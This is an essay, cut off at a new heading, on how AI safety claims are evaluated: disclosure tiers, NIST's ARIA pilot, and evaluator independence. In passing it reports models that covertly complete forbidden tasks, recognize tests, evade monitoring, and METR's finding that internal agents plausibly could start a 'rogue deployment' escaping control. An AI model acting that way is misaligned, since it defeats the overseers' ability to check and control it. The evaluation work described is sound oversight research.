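STREAM covers what developers should report, but not what should happen to a claim whose evidence stays secret. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at the University of Oxford propose a rule for papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

The rule would apply when a paper argues that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. A benchmark score would count only if the authors used it to support such a conclusion. The rule would automatically cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would also cover any model that the authors had tested for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking on its own. The results of those tests would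 not matter, because otherwise authors could escape the rule by reporting that they had found nothing.

Authors would submit a claim inventory with an entry for each safety claim. The entry would state:

- the exact claim and the evidence someone would need in order to check it
- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- whether the test ran offline or in live use, and with what tools and judge
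- the main sources of uncertainty, such as the judge's error rate or the chance that the model recognized the test
- which of three disclosure tiers the claim belongs to, and why

Public disclosure is the default. Controlled disclosure is for evidence that would be risky to publish but that a confidential panel can examine. Restricted disclosure is for evidence that even the panel cannot see. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that a claim must be no stronger than its checkable evidence supports, which they call "right-scaling". A claim that relies on restricted evidence may stay in the paper as background, but it cannot support the conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

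Developers who claim that "an external red team found no uplift above the threshold" almost never publish the red team's protocol or the reason for the threshold, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. Uplift here means how much the model would help someone trying to build a weapon. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' rule, the claim would change with the tier.

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the paper may claim |
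|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone sees the prompts, the protocol, the marking rules, the exact model version, and the threshold with the reason for it | The red team found no uplift above the threshold under the published conditions |
| 2. Controlled | A confidential panel sees all of this. The public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and the panel's statement | A panel that examined the evidence found the conclusion adequately supported for the version and conditions tested |
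| 3. Restricted | No outside reviewer sees it. The authors explain why even a confidential review is impossible | An external team tested the model for this risk |

Most biological red teaming would probably belong in the second tier, and the paper gives an invented example. A developer tests a model on 2,400 prompts about weapons and concludes that it stays below a threshold for "medium uplift". The panel accepts the conclusion with three caveats. The grading model's verdicts differed from those of human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers, the developer tested the model without agent software, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognized a test. The first caveat could change the result if the model were close to the threshold, because an 8% error rate across the full set would mean about 190 misjudged answers.

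The imaginary panel overlooks the more basic problem that a set of prompts with no human participants or comparison group cannot measure uplift directly. If the panel applied the rule strictly, it would narrow the claim to something like "the model gave few dangerous answers to these prompts".

### The Mythos Preview reports

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that standards of evidence in AI safety are lower for claims with greater consequences, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report an ordinary image-recognition result release their code and test set, while a developer who says that a model poses little risk to society may show almost nothing. In the paper's table of five kinds of claim, reproducibility falls as the consequences rise.

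The ranking is plausible but rests on the authors' judgment rather than a scored sample of claims. The authors also rate the ordinary end of the scale too favorably, given the weak statistics that Bean and colleagues found in most benchmark papers.

Their main example is the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They chose it because Anthropic disclosed more than most developers and outsiders also published evaluations. But they write that key sections of the risk report are still redacted, the capability tests rely heavily on internal methods, and third parties cannot reproduce the safety claims.

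The point about redaction is overstated. No section of the *Alignment Risk Update* is missing. Footnotes mark cuts inside sections, and the first 48 pages have at least ten of them, nine for intellectual property and one for public safety. The notes don't show how much text Anthropic removed, so a cut could be a single number or a whole page. The public text also contains plenty of unflattering material, such as Anthropic's statement that its alignment audit failed to detect a model its own researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The Oxford paper describes the redacted report but cites a different document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which sets out the rules for such reports.

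The complaint about internal methods is fair. One of the two main tests of whether the model could secretly carry out a forbidden task is private, as are the internal transcripts and much of the software that Anthropic used to test its monitoring. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the report to say that one red-teaming exercise had covered a key component of the system that monitors training, not all of it. Outsiders who can't see the system have little chance of catching such a mistake.

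Third parties could not reproduce the claims either, mainly because Anthropic had released the model only to selected customers. Most researchers could not have rerun the tests even with the unredacted text. Nor could they have reproduced the benchmark scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on the same day. The example therefore shows that outsiders could not check important safety claims, but it doesn't show that those claims were harder to check than routine capability scores.

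The proposal would not have applied to the risk report it uses as an example, because that report was not a conference paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the prestige of peer review and will accept conditions to get it. That may be true of developers' research papers, but companies justify releases mainly in reports they publish themselves. A regulator or a customer could still apply the same tiers to those reports.

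### Who vets the reviewers?

Few people are qualified to review evidence about biological weapons or advanced hacking, and many of them have worked with the companies whose claims they would check. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms. Academic members could not have taken money from a leading AI developer in the past two years. Members would also have to step aside if they had recently written a paper with the submitting authors, held shares in the company or had close family working there. Government institutes and independent evaluators would provide secure premises, and the conference would choose among them so that authors could not choose a lenient one.

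The rules have gaps. The main text limits the panel to academics and staff of government institutes, but the appendix also admits outside evaluators such as METR if no single developer provides most of their funding. An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer and 40% from another would qualify. The main text also excludes anyone who has collaborated with the submitting organization, while the appendix mentions only shared authorship and financial or family ties. Under the appendix's looser rule, the METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring might be able to review Anthropic's claims about it.

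Even so, these rules are stricter than the ones developers have set for themselves. At Anthropic, technical employees and an internal stress-testing team can read the unredacted risk report, and the company said that some external reviewers would too. It asks all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted". In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, taking part of the decision away from the managers whose work is under review.

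### Do tiers invite over-classification?

A developer that is allowed to withhold dangerous details will be tempted to call embarrassing details dangerous. The restricted tier discourages this because authors who choose it have to give up their main conclusion. The temptation is greater when authors choose between the first two tiers, because a confidential review still gives a claim strong support without requiring them to publish anything embarrassing.

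In the Oxford proposal, authors must justify their choice in writing, and the panel can move a claim to the public tier. The conference can reject a paper whose authors chose secrecy in bad faith. The panel would not exist in the first year, so ordinary reviewers would check only that the inventory was complete and coherent. In the second year, the panel would take at most five papers per cycle.

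The proposal is also unclear about trade secrets. Its definition of the public tier mentions risks of misuse and risks to security, privacy and legal interests, but not commercial harm. Yet the proposal lets a single reviewer check test software that is proprietary but harmless, which implies that commercial secrets do qualify for controlled disclosure. This matters because most of the redaction notes in the Mythos Preview report cite intellectual property. One of them is attached to the passage about gaps in monitoring, where the text itself gives a security reason. A short public explanation of each cut, with its approximate length, would make over-classification easier to spot. STREAM's sample question already gives the length of its missing passages.

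Until developers provide something similar, readers have to guess what has been left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi welcomed how much Anthropic revealed in its August 2026 report, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### Does a confidential check count as replication?

The panel in the Oxford proposal would receive the score for each prompt, so it could check whether the headline result is reproducible and robust. But replicating the result would require new prompts or a second red team.

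The panel would have little time for work like METR's attack on a single monitoring system, which took three weeks. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among all the members, or six to twelve hours each. The proposed label for these papers, "Confidentially Reviewed", is suitably modest.

This approach is modelled on ACM's badges for papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe separate marks for materials that are available, materials that reviewers have examined, and results that others have validated. Authors can show proprietary materials to reviewers without releasing them. Because the marks are separate, a paper can earn credit for letting reviewers inspect its software without implying that anyone has confirmed its findings. A confidential panel could be just as precise by stating which checks it ran, and whether it used the model or only read the developer's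 records.

The public's ability to judge a review also depends on what is published about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes four levels of publicity: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot assess the review's scope, quality or conclusions, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. A statement that a review took place provides only limited assurance.

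SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much a summary can convey. SecureBio, which designs biology tests for AI models, had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. It reported that the model outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of knowledge, and that the results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio produced new evidence by running its own tests, which a panel reading the developer's files would not do.

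## The case for documenting context instead of seeking exact repetition

A vetted reviewer with full access to a field test of the meal-planning chatbot could confirm that the evaluators counted the results correctly. But the people in the test were office workers planning dinners at home, and a hospital kitchen manager considering the chatbot needs to know whether catering staff who cook for patients would get similar results.

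Some researchers think that documenting the context of a test matters more than repeating it exactly. The effects of an AI system depend on who uses it, what they want and where they use it, so a second test with new people will always differ from the first. On this view, evaluators should describe the people, tasks and setting fully enough for readers to judge whether a finding applies to their own situation, and to adapt the test if it doesn't.

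### First-order and second-order effects

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues sort the effects of AI by how far they are from the system. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, such as an accurate answer or a toxic one. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using it, including changes in their behaviour and work. Third-order effects are broader changes in society.

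If the meal planner puts nuts in a nut-free recipe, that is a first-order effect. The second-order effects depend on the user. One parent spots the nuts and leaves them out, while another comes to trust the chatbot and stops reading labels.

Benchmarks send fixed prompts to a system that nobody is using, so they measure first-order effects, and their results can mislead a buyer. For example, a chatbot that suggests ingredients a user must avoid more often than its rival does could still do less harm if it reminds people to check every packet. Ranking the two by how often they suggest such ingredients would then wrongly favor the more harmful one.

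Reproducibility is still one of Schwartz and colleagues' three requirements for every evaluation, and they count unstable model versions and missing experimental detail among the obstacles to it. They credit preregistration and open-science rules with only "varying levels of improvement" in the social sciences. But they don't explain what reproducibility should mean for a test whose participants and setting will never recur. The Center for Open Science's definitions suggest that other researchers can reproduce a field test by reanalysing its saved data, even if they could never stage it again, so a full record is essential on this view too.

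### What field tests and red teaming need

According to Schwartz and colleagues, evaluators and the people affected start, before anyone opens a chatbot, by agreeing on the problem, the outcomes that matter and what would probably happen without the evaluation. They also turn vague ideas into definitions that everyone can apply. For the meal planner, they would have to decide whether a "safe" recipe may include an ingredient that sometimes contains traces of nuts.

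The paper then lists what a field test needs:

- several sessions over days or weeks, so that evaluators can see how people adapt to the system
- random assignment and blinding, to reduce bias
- observations of what people do, alongside surveys, logs and the system's outputs
- scenarios that balance realism against participants' safety, under a protocol for research on people
- a scheme for describing what happened in each conversation, beyond marking answers right or wrong

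Red teaming needs detailed instructions, rules of engagement, a written policy that defines a violation, and psychological support for the testers. It also needs testers with varied backgrounds. Experts find sophisticated attacks, members of the public find failures that experts would not think of, and programs can try many prompts quickly. Schwartz and colleagues suggest asking red teamers what they regard as harmful and publishing positionality statements, in which people describe the background and assumptions they bring to the work. A tester with coeliac disease might count a vague warning about gluten as a failure that other testers would let pass.

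Random assignment and blinding also appear in the trial guidelines, so the two views are closer than they may appear. The main difference is that supporters of trial standards want to estimate an effect for a stated population, while Schwartz and colleagues want to know how the effect came about, so that people elsewhere can judge whether it would happen to them. They concede that this work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that even feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal effects on society.

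### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried out many of these ideas in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program. Several people who wrote *Reality Check*, including Schwartz, had helped design it. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications.

The meal planner was one of three scenarios in the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), each of which stood in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing anything past a given episode. This stood in for protecting dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. Meal Planner stood in for systems that serve some groups of people worse than others. In Pathfinder, the application planned a trip,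 and the risk was that it would confidently state falsehoods.

The substitutes let NIST observe how people extract information without exposing anyone to dangerous information. Their weakness is construct validity. A chatbot that reveals how a sitcom ends might still refuse to discuss pathogens, because developers put far more effort into training models to refuse requests about pathogens. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) says that each series of evaluations will have to establish how well the scenarios approximate the real risks.

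Every application went through model testing, red teaming and field testing. Developers had to make sure that each session began from the same state and that this state did not change during testing. Testers used a single interface that hid which application they were talking to.

The model tests used 16 prompts: three for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One TV prompt was a request for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22. The next was an innocent question about who Chandler's love interests were, which is hard to answer without a spoiler.

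Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether they had changed strategy. Before each scenario, field testers chatted with an application about any topic they liked. They then worked through the scenario and filled in a questionnaire about it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents results for three of the applications and reports 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

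Nineteen people are enough to try out a questionnaire but not to estimate a failure rate. If two of them received a forbidden ingredient, the rate would be 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 33%.

The pilot also did not measure second-order effects. Participants reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but no one checked whether they did. The rules allowed an application to adapt to its user only within a session, so the pilot could not show how a chatbot and its user change each other over weeks. Measuring only outputs, impressions and intentions is reasonable for a pilot, but the main claim of *Reality Check*, that such methods can capture AI's longer-term effects, still needs to be tested.

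### How many conversations broke the rules?

In ARIA, a guardrail is a rule about what an application may tell the user and what it must withhold. An application violates it by releasing prohibited content or by refusing permitted content. NIST (2025) had seven annotators label 508 conversations, and four of the annotators judged whether the application had violated a guardrail.

Those four annotators made 964 judgments, or about 1.9 per conversation. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases they did not reach the question, because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier one. The violation rate depends on how an analyst treats the uncertain cases.

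| Treatment of the uncertain cases | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out "unable to determine" | 185 out of 630 | 29% |
| Count "unable to determine" as no violation | 185 out of 741 | 25% |
| Count "unable to determine" as a violation | 296 out of 741 | 40% |
| Also count the 223 skipped questions, and treat every uncertain case as no violation | 185 out of 964 | 19% |

NIST labels these judgments "non-calibrated" and also gives a calibrated set with 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a violation rate of 18%. The change in rate does not by itself show that the annotators were too strict at first and that calibration corrected them.

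In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues describe calibration as a stage of annotation in which annotators regularly discuss difficult cases. A formal review then tries to settle their disagreements by consensus. If the annotators still cannot agree, NIST records their different answers instead of taking a majority vote. This is sensible, because a conversation that divides trained annotators may be ambiguous, and a majority vote would hide that.

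However, this was the plan for ARIA, and the appendix with the pilot's annotation counts does not specify which conversations the 267 calibrated decisions cover. If each decision settles one conversation, 241 of the 508 are missing. They might be conversations that the annotators agreed on from the start, that they never agreed on, or that nobody reviewed. With them included, the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 10% (49 of 508) to 57% (290 of 508).

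The unit of counting may also have changed, because in the first set a conversation that two annotators both marked as a violation counts twice. The 18% is therefore not a corrected version of the 29%, and the difference between them does not measure the effect of calibration. NIST could fix this by stating in one sentence which conversations are in each set.

### How the CoRIx score works

NIST combines the annotators' labels with the testers' questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. CoRIx is a tree of scores, so a reader can follow a high figure down to the questions that produced it. For the meal planner, the calculation runs as follows:

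1. Convert every label and questionnaire answer to the 0–10 scale, and summarize the answers to each question.
2. Combine the questions, keeping annotators and testers separate. In the model test, the annotators' five scores were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30.
3. Average the annotators' score with the testers' score. This gives 3.39 for red teaming and 2.80 for field testing. The model test had no human testers, so its score stays at 6.30.
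4. Take the highest of the three results, which is 6.30.

Taking the highest score prevents a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad one in another. Averaging would have given 4.16. The drawback is that the meal planner's overall score comes entirely from the model test, which had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores in this test come from small samples.

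They offer three possible reasons why the model test went so much worse than the field test: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application handled isolated prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble real use. The wording of the prompts lends some support to the last two. In one, the writer is surprised that the ingredients do not include cheese, which makes sense only as a reply to an earlier recipe. Anyone repeating the test needs to know whether the application could see the earlier prompts.

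Lower in the tree, NIST gives every question equal weight. In red teaming, a recipe with forbidden ingredients affects the annotators' score no more than stilted conversation does. Supporters say readers can adapt a record like this. Someone with a nut allergy, who would disagree with the equal weighting, can ignore it and go straight to the annotators' scores for guardrail violations, which were 5.33 in the model test, 4.24 in red teaming and 2.50 in field testing.

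The detail also helps readers spot odd results. In the field test of TV Spoilers, annotators gave guardrail violations a score of 3.26, while the testers' own answers about spoilers came to 0.0. The gap could be real, since people who have not seen a series may not recognize a spoiler. But it could also come from the scoring method, because under the design document NIST averages annotators' labels and takes the median of questionnaire answers. Even if a third of the testers had complained about spoilers, the median would still have been zero.

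The scores for superfluous information are nearly identical across the three applications, at 4.69 for all three in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Applications doing different jobs would rarely match so closely, so the scores may reflect the labelling or the calculation more than what the applications wrote. Under the design document, annotators rate superfluous information only in conversations that broke a guardrail. If NIST followed that procedure, the tree averages scores from only those conversations with scores from all conversations.

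NIST decided which questions would count towards the score, a mapping it calls a crosswalk, after testing had finished. The field-test score uses five of the 13 rating questions, on topics such as helpfulness and accuracy, and leaves out those about trust and whether people would use the application again. The selection looks reasonable, and nothing suggests that NIST chose questions to make anyone's results look better. Still, an evaluator who has seen the answers can choose the questions that give a preferred result, a problem that preregistration addresses. In future, NIST plans to do the mapping while designing the questions.

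The three published overall scores are 2.88 for the travel planner, 4.29 for the TV application and 6.30 for the meal planner. NIST warns that comparing them is not meaningful because the applications and tasks differ. Greenberg and colleagues add that CoRIx does not yet express uncertainty, so they use it to describe each application rather than to rank them. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the program is not designed for oversight or certification.

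### What an outsider could rerun

Publishing prompts, instructions, questionnaires and scores makes some checks of the pilot easy, but others require material from NIST or the developers.

| Check | What NIST has published | What else an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the overall scores | The score for each question and the rules for combining them | Nothing. The results match, apart from rounding |
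| Recalculate the score for each question | Summaries of the labels and answers | The individual labels and answers |
| Check whether annotators judged correctly | The definition of a violation | The conversations and the annotators' reference material |
| Repeat the model tests | All 16 prompts | The same applications, which NIST reached through the developers' systems |
| Repeat the red teaming or field tests | The testers' instructions and questionnaires | New participants and the same applications |

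The first check succeeds completely, but it confirms only the arithmetic. The third check matters most to someone who wants to know whether the meal planner is safe, and it depends on the conversations. According to the design document, NIST planned to anonymize the conversations and release them after each series of evaluations.

An outsider could also give the same instructions and questionnaires to catering staff who use a different chatbot. This would not replicate the pilot, because the people and the system would be different, but it would be more useful to the hospital manager than an exact repetition. The published material is good enough for such a study, and in that respect the pilot does what supporters of the contextual view want.

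### Recording how evaluators choose scenarios

Readers may know exactly what a test involved but not why the evaluators chose that situation. For example, a developer could test its meal planner only on dinners for healthy adults and document every detail. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene et al., May 2026), a collaboration between NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a way to make this choice visible.

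Experts in an industry first fill in a worksheet covering the use of AI, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The worksheet separates direct users from indirect ones, who are affected by the system without operating it. In a hospital kitchen, the cook would be a direct user and the patient an indirect one, so a questionnaire for the cook alone would miss illness among patients.

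Choong and colleagues tried the method with 17 experts from American financial services, who described uses such as cyber defence, reporting suspicious transactions and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand six uses into 107 scenarios in three steps. It wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a story and an objective for red teamers. Two of the researchers checked all the scenarios, and people reviewed the output of each step before the model went on.

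Because the paper describes the process, readers can see its biases. The experts chose their "top" uses without a definition of "top", and usually picked ones that promised large productivity gains. Every use was internal to the company. Some experts said that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, so the failures that worry them most may be missing from the list. Many experts also came from very large institutions, which have more money for AI than small banks do.

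The paper includes a set of questions for judging whether a scenario is ready for use, but the researchers have not yet formally tested it with experts. The set needs some editing first, because the questions for judging a red-teaming objective repeat two of the questions about the use case, apparently by mistake. The researchers also don't specify how similar two scenarios must be for their results to be fairly compared. Their method can show that two evaluators tested different situations, but not yet whether the difference matters. The same problem affects comparisons between red teams.

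### When context becomes an excuse

This view risks letting "context" excuse any failure to replicate. Because no two field tests are identical, a team whose result isn't replicated can always point to some difference, such as older participants, hotter weather or a new chatbot logo. If evaluators accept every such explanation, no evidence could contradict the original claim.

Supporters of the contextual view have reason to take this seriously. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues cite the philosopher Karl Popper on the importance of tests that a theory could fail, and say that ARIA should give people a chance to refute its methods. To meet that standard, evaluators who explain a result by its context have to treat the explanation as a prediction and test it.

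Suppose the first field test of the meal planner found a forbidden ingredient in 24 of 200 conversations (12%), and a second test finds one in 60 of 200 (30%). The first team replies that more of the new participants had several allergies, which makes meals harder to plan. If the first team recorded each person's allergies, anyone can check how much of the gap this difference explains.

| | Failures in the first test | People in the second test | Failures expected in the second test |
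|---|---|---|---|
| One allergy | 16 of 160 (10%) | 80 | 8 |
| Several allergies | 8 of 40 (20%) | 120 | 24 |
| Total | 24 of 200 (12%) | 200 | 32 (16%) |

The difference in allergies is real, but it raises the expected rate only from 12% to 16%, which accounts for 4 of the 18 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to account for the rest, so the first team needs another explanation or has to accept that its result did not hold up.

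The first team could still search its records until it found a difference that seemed to explain the second result. Two rules would make this harder. Evaluators should state in advance which features of the context they expect to matter, and in which direction. If they think of an explanation only after seeing the second result, they should call it a guess until someone has tested it on new people. Both rules come from the case for trial standards, and the contextual view is weaker without them.

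The check also needs a large sample. For the pilot, Schwartz and colleagues planned to record field testers' demographics, personality and experience with language models, which would be the right information for comparing groups. But with 19 field testers, some groups would contain only two or three people. Future ARIA field tests may involve several thousand, according to the pilot plan.

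## The case for putting the evaluator's independence first

Even in a detailed record of a field test, the writers can be only as candid as their independence allows. Suppose the developer of the meal planner pays a laboratory to run the test, under a contract that lets the developer cut off access to the chatbot and delete passages from the report. Even if the laboratory publishes its questionnaires, instructions and a full description of the sample, readers cannot tell whether it looked hard for the worst failures, or found some and had to leave them out.

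Some people put the evaluator's independence first because, they argue, published methods mean little if the company under evaluation chooses the evaluator, pays for the work, limits what the evaluator can see or edits the result. Even an evaluator who reports every number honestly may have picked the easier of two reasonable tests with next year's contract in mind.

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

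### How a company can influence its evaluator

A company can get a flattering result just by choosing the right evaluator. Suppose five honest laboratories would test the meal planner in slightly different ways, and the failure rates they report would follow a normal distribution with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A company that picks a laboratory at random can expect a failure rate of 12%, while a company that knows from past work which laboratory has the most lenient methods can expect about 7%. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, experts raise this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both choose their own reviewers.

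Funding is the most familiar way for a developer to influence an evaluator. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR, the nonprofit that attacked Anthropic's monitoring, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they bill for use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could raise the cost of work unrelated to its own assessment.

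An evaluator who owns shares in a company can lose money by criticizing it. The risk is greater around the company's stock market launch, when a single report might move the price. The prospect of a future job can also discourage criticism, without any money changing hands, because few organizations hire people with evaluators' skills and the companies being evaluated are among those that pay best.

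A company can also exert pressure through access. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, and an evaluator who expects to need access again may hesitate to publish a harsh report. Access to staff matters too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

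Evaluators may need privacy from the company as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, outsiders can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or their results. A developer that can read the test prompts as they arrive could learn which weaknesses the evaluators have found and fix those few before the test ends. Reuters found a measure under discussion that would make this worse by having the company's employees observe the evaluators at work, to prevent leaks of trade secrets.

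The last route is review before publication. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause is reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but a trade secret may also be the main evidence of a danger.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A case from January 2025 shows how a contract can prevent even a basic disclosure. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch first publicly acknowledged the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on the problems. Earlier models had scored about 2%.

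Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying until it came up in an online discussion the following month. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, then explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

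None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it a few months later, but OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. The late disclosure still did harm. Contributors had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work on a project for OpenAI, and readers first saw the benchmark without knowing that a company whose models it would rank had paid for it. Epoch's good intentions could not fix this once it had signed the contract, so rules on independence have to cover what evaluators may agree to as well as how they behave afterwards.

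### What AEF-1 requires

The most developed rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard as covering independence, access and transparency. METR staff helped write the standard, which METR now applies to itself.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes a set of conditions for evaluator independence and quotes the main ones. Section 2.2 of those conditions requires that the system provider, the company under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A closing checklist turns the conditions into specific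 questions, such as whether any evaluation staff also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

If the meal planner's developer controls a laboratory, the laboratory fails the first condition whatever it discloses. A laboratory whose dietitian works part-time for the developer can still meet the second condition by telling readers about the job. AEF-1 therefore bans one kind of relationship and leaves readers to judge the others. Disclosure is easier to comply with than a ban and keeps more experts available, but readers who learn of the dietitian's conflict can't work out how much it changed the scores.

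### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company. The Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They set five conditions:

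- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts, and take no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies do not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
- Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company may redact only for a limited time and for specified reasons.
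- Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on even after publishing them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition is the hardest to enforce. A lawsuit or a cancelled grant is visible, but a company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can say it wanted different expertise, and that may be true. Fixed terms that outlast the first report would help, as would having someone other than the company decide on renewal.

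The third condition could permit a lot of redaction, because intellectual property is one of the allowed reasons. The signatories limit this to "critical interests" but don't say who decides what is critical. They do accept that the list is incomplete and that embedded evaluators should add to wider outside scrutiny instead of replacing it.

### What an audit card contains

Readers can't judge an evaluator's independence without knowing the terms on which the evaluator worked. *Audit cards* are a proposed format for reporting those terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation and identifies six kinds of context that evaluators should report, along with their justifications, limitations and assumptions. Evaluators can add this information to an existing system card instead of producing another document. A card for the meal planner might look like this.

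| Kind of context | What the laboratory might report |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Two dietitians and a programmer ran the test. One of the dietitians consulted for the developer last year |
| Evaluation scope | The test covered allergies but not diabetes or eating disorders |
| Methodology | The dietitians marked 200 conversations by written rules |
| Resource access | The laboratory had the public chatbot for two weeks and never saw its hidden instructions |
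| Process integrity | The developer paid a fixed fee, knew the test dates and could not see the prompts |
| Review mechanisms | The developer commented on a draft and asked for two changes. The laboratory made one |

Much of this overlaps with the test record described at the start, but that record would not include the consulting work, the fee or the two requested changes. The last row is especially useful because readers can see that the company had a chance to change the report and what happened as a result. A card is still the evaluator's own account, and a strict confidentiality clause in the contract could keep half of these entries blank.

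### METR's assessments of May 2026

METR published two assessments in May 2026 that show what an evaluator can do without being paid by the company it assesses. The first reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the dangers of automating AI research. METR (2026) argued that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such surveys.

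METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what the reviewers saw, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, so an outsider can tell which criticisms anyone could check and which require trusting METR.

The second assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by the nonprofit METR, was larger and covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information such as how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

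METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies could therefore veto evidence, and they had reason to do so because the report was about their agents escaping control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could learn little from that statement if METR always made it, but METR did not make it in its next major assessment.

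### The November assessment of Anthropic

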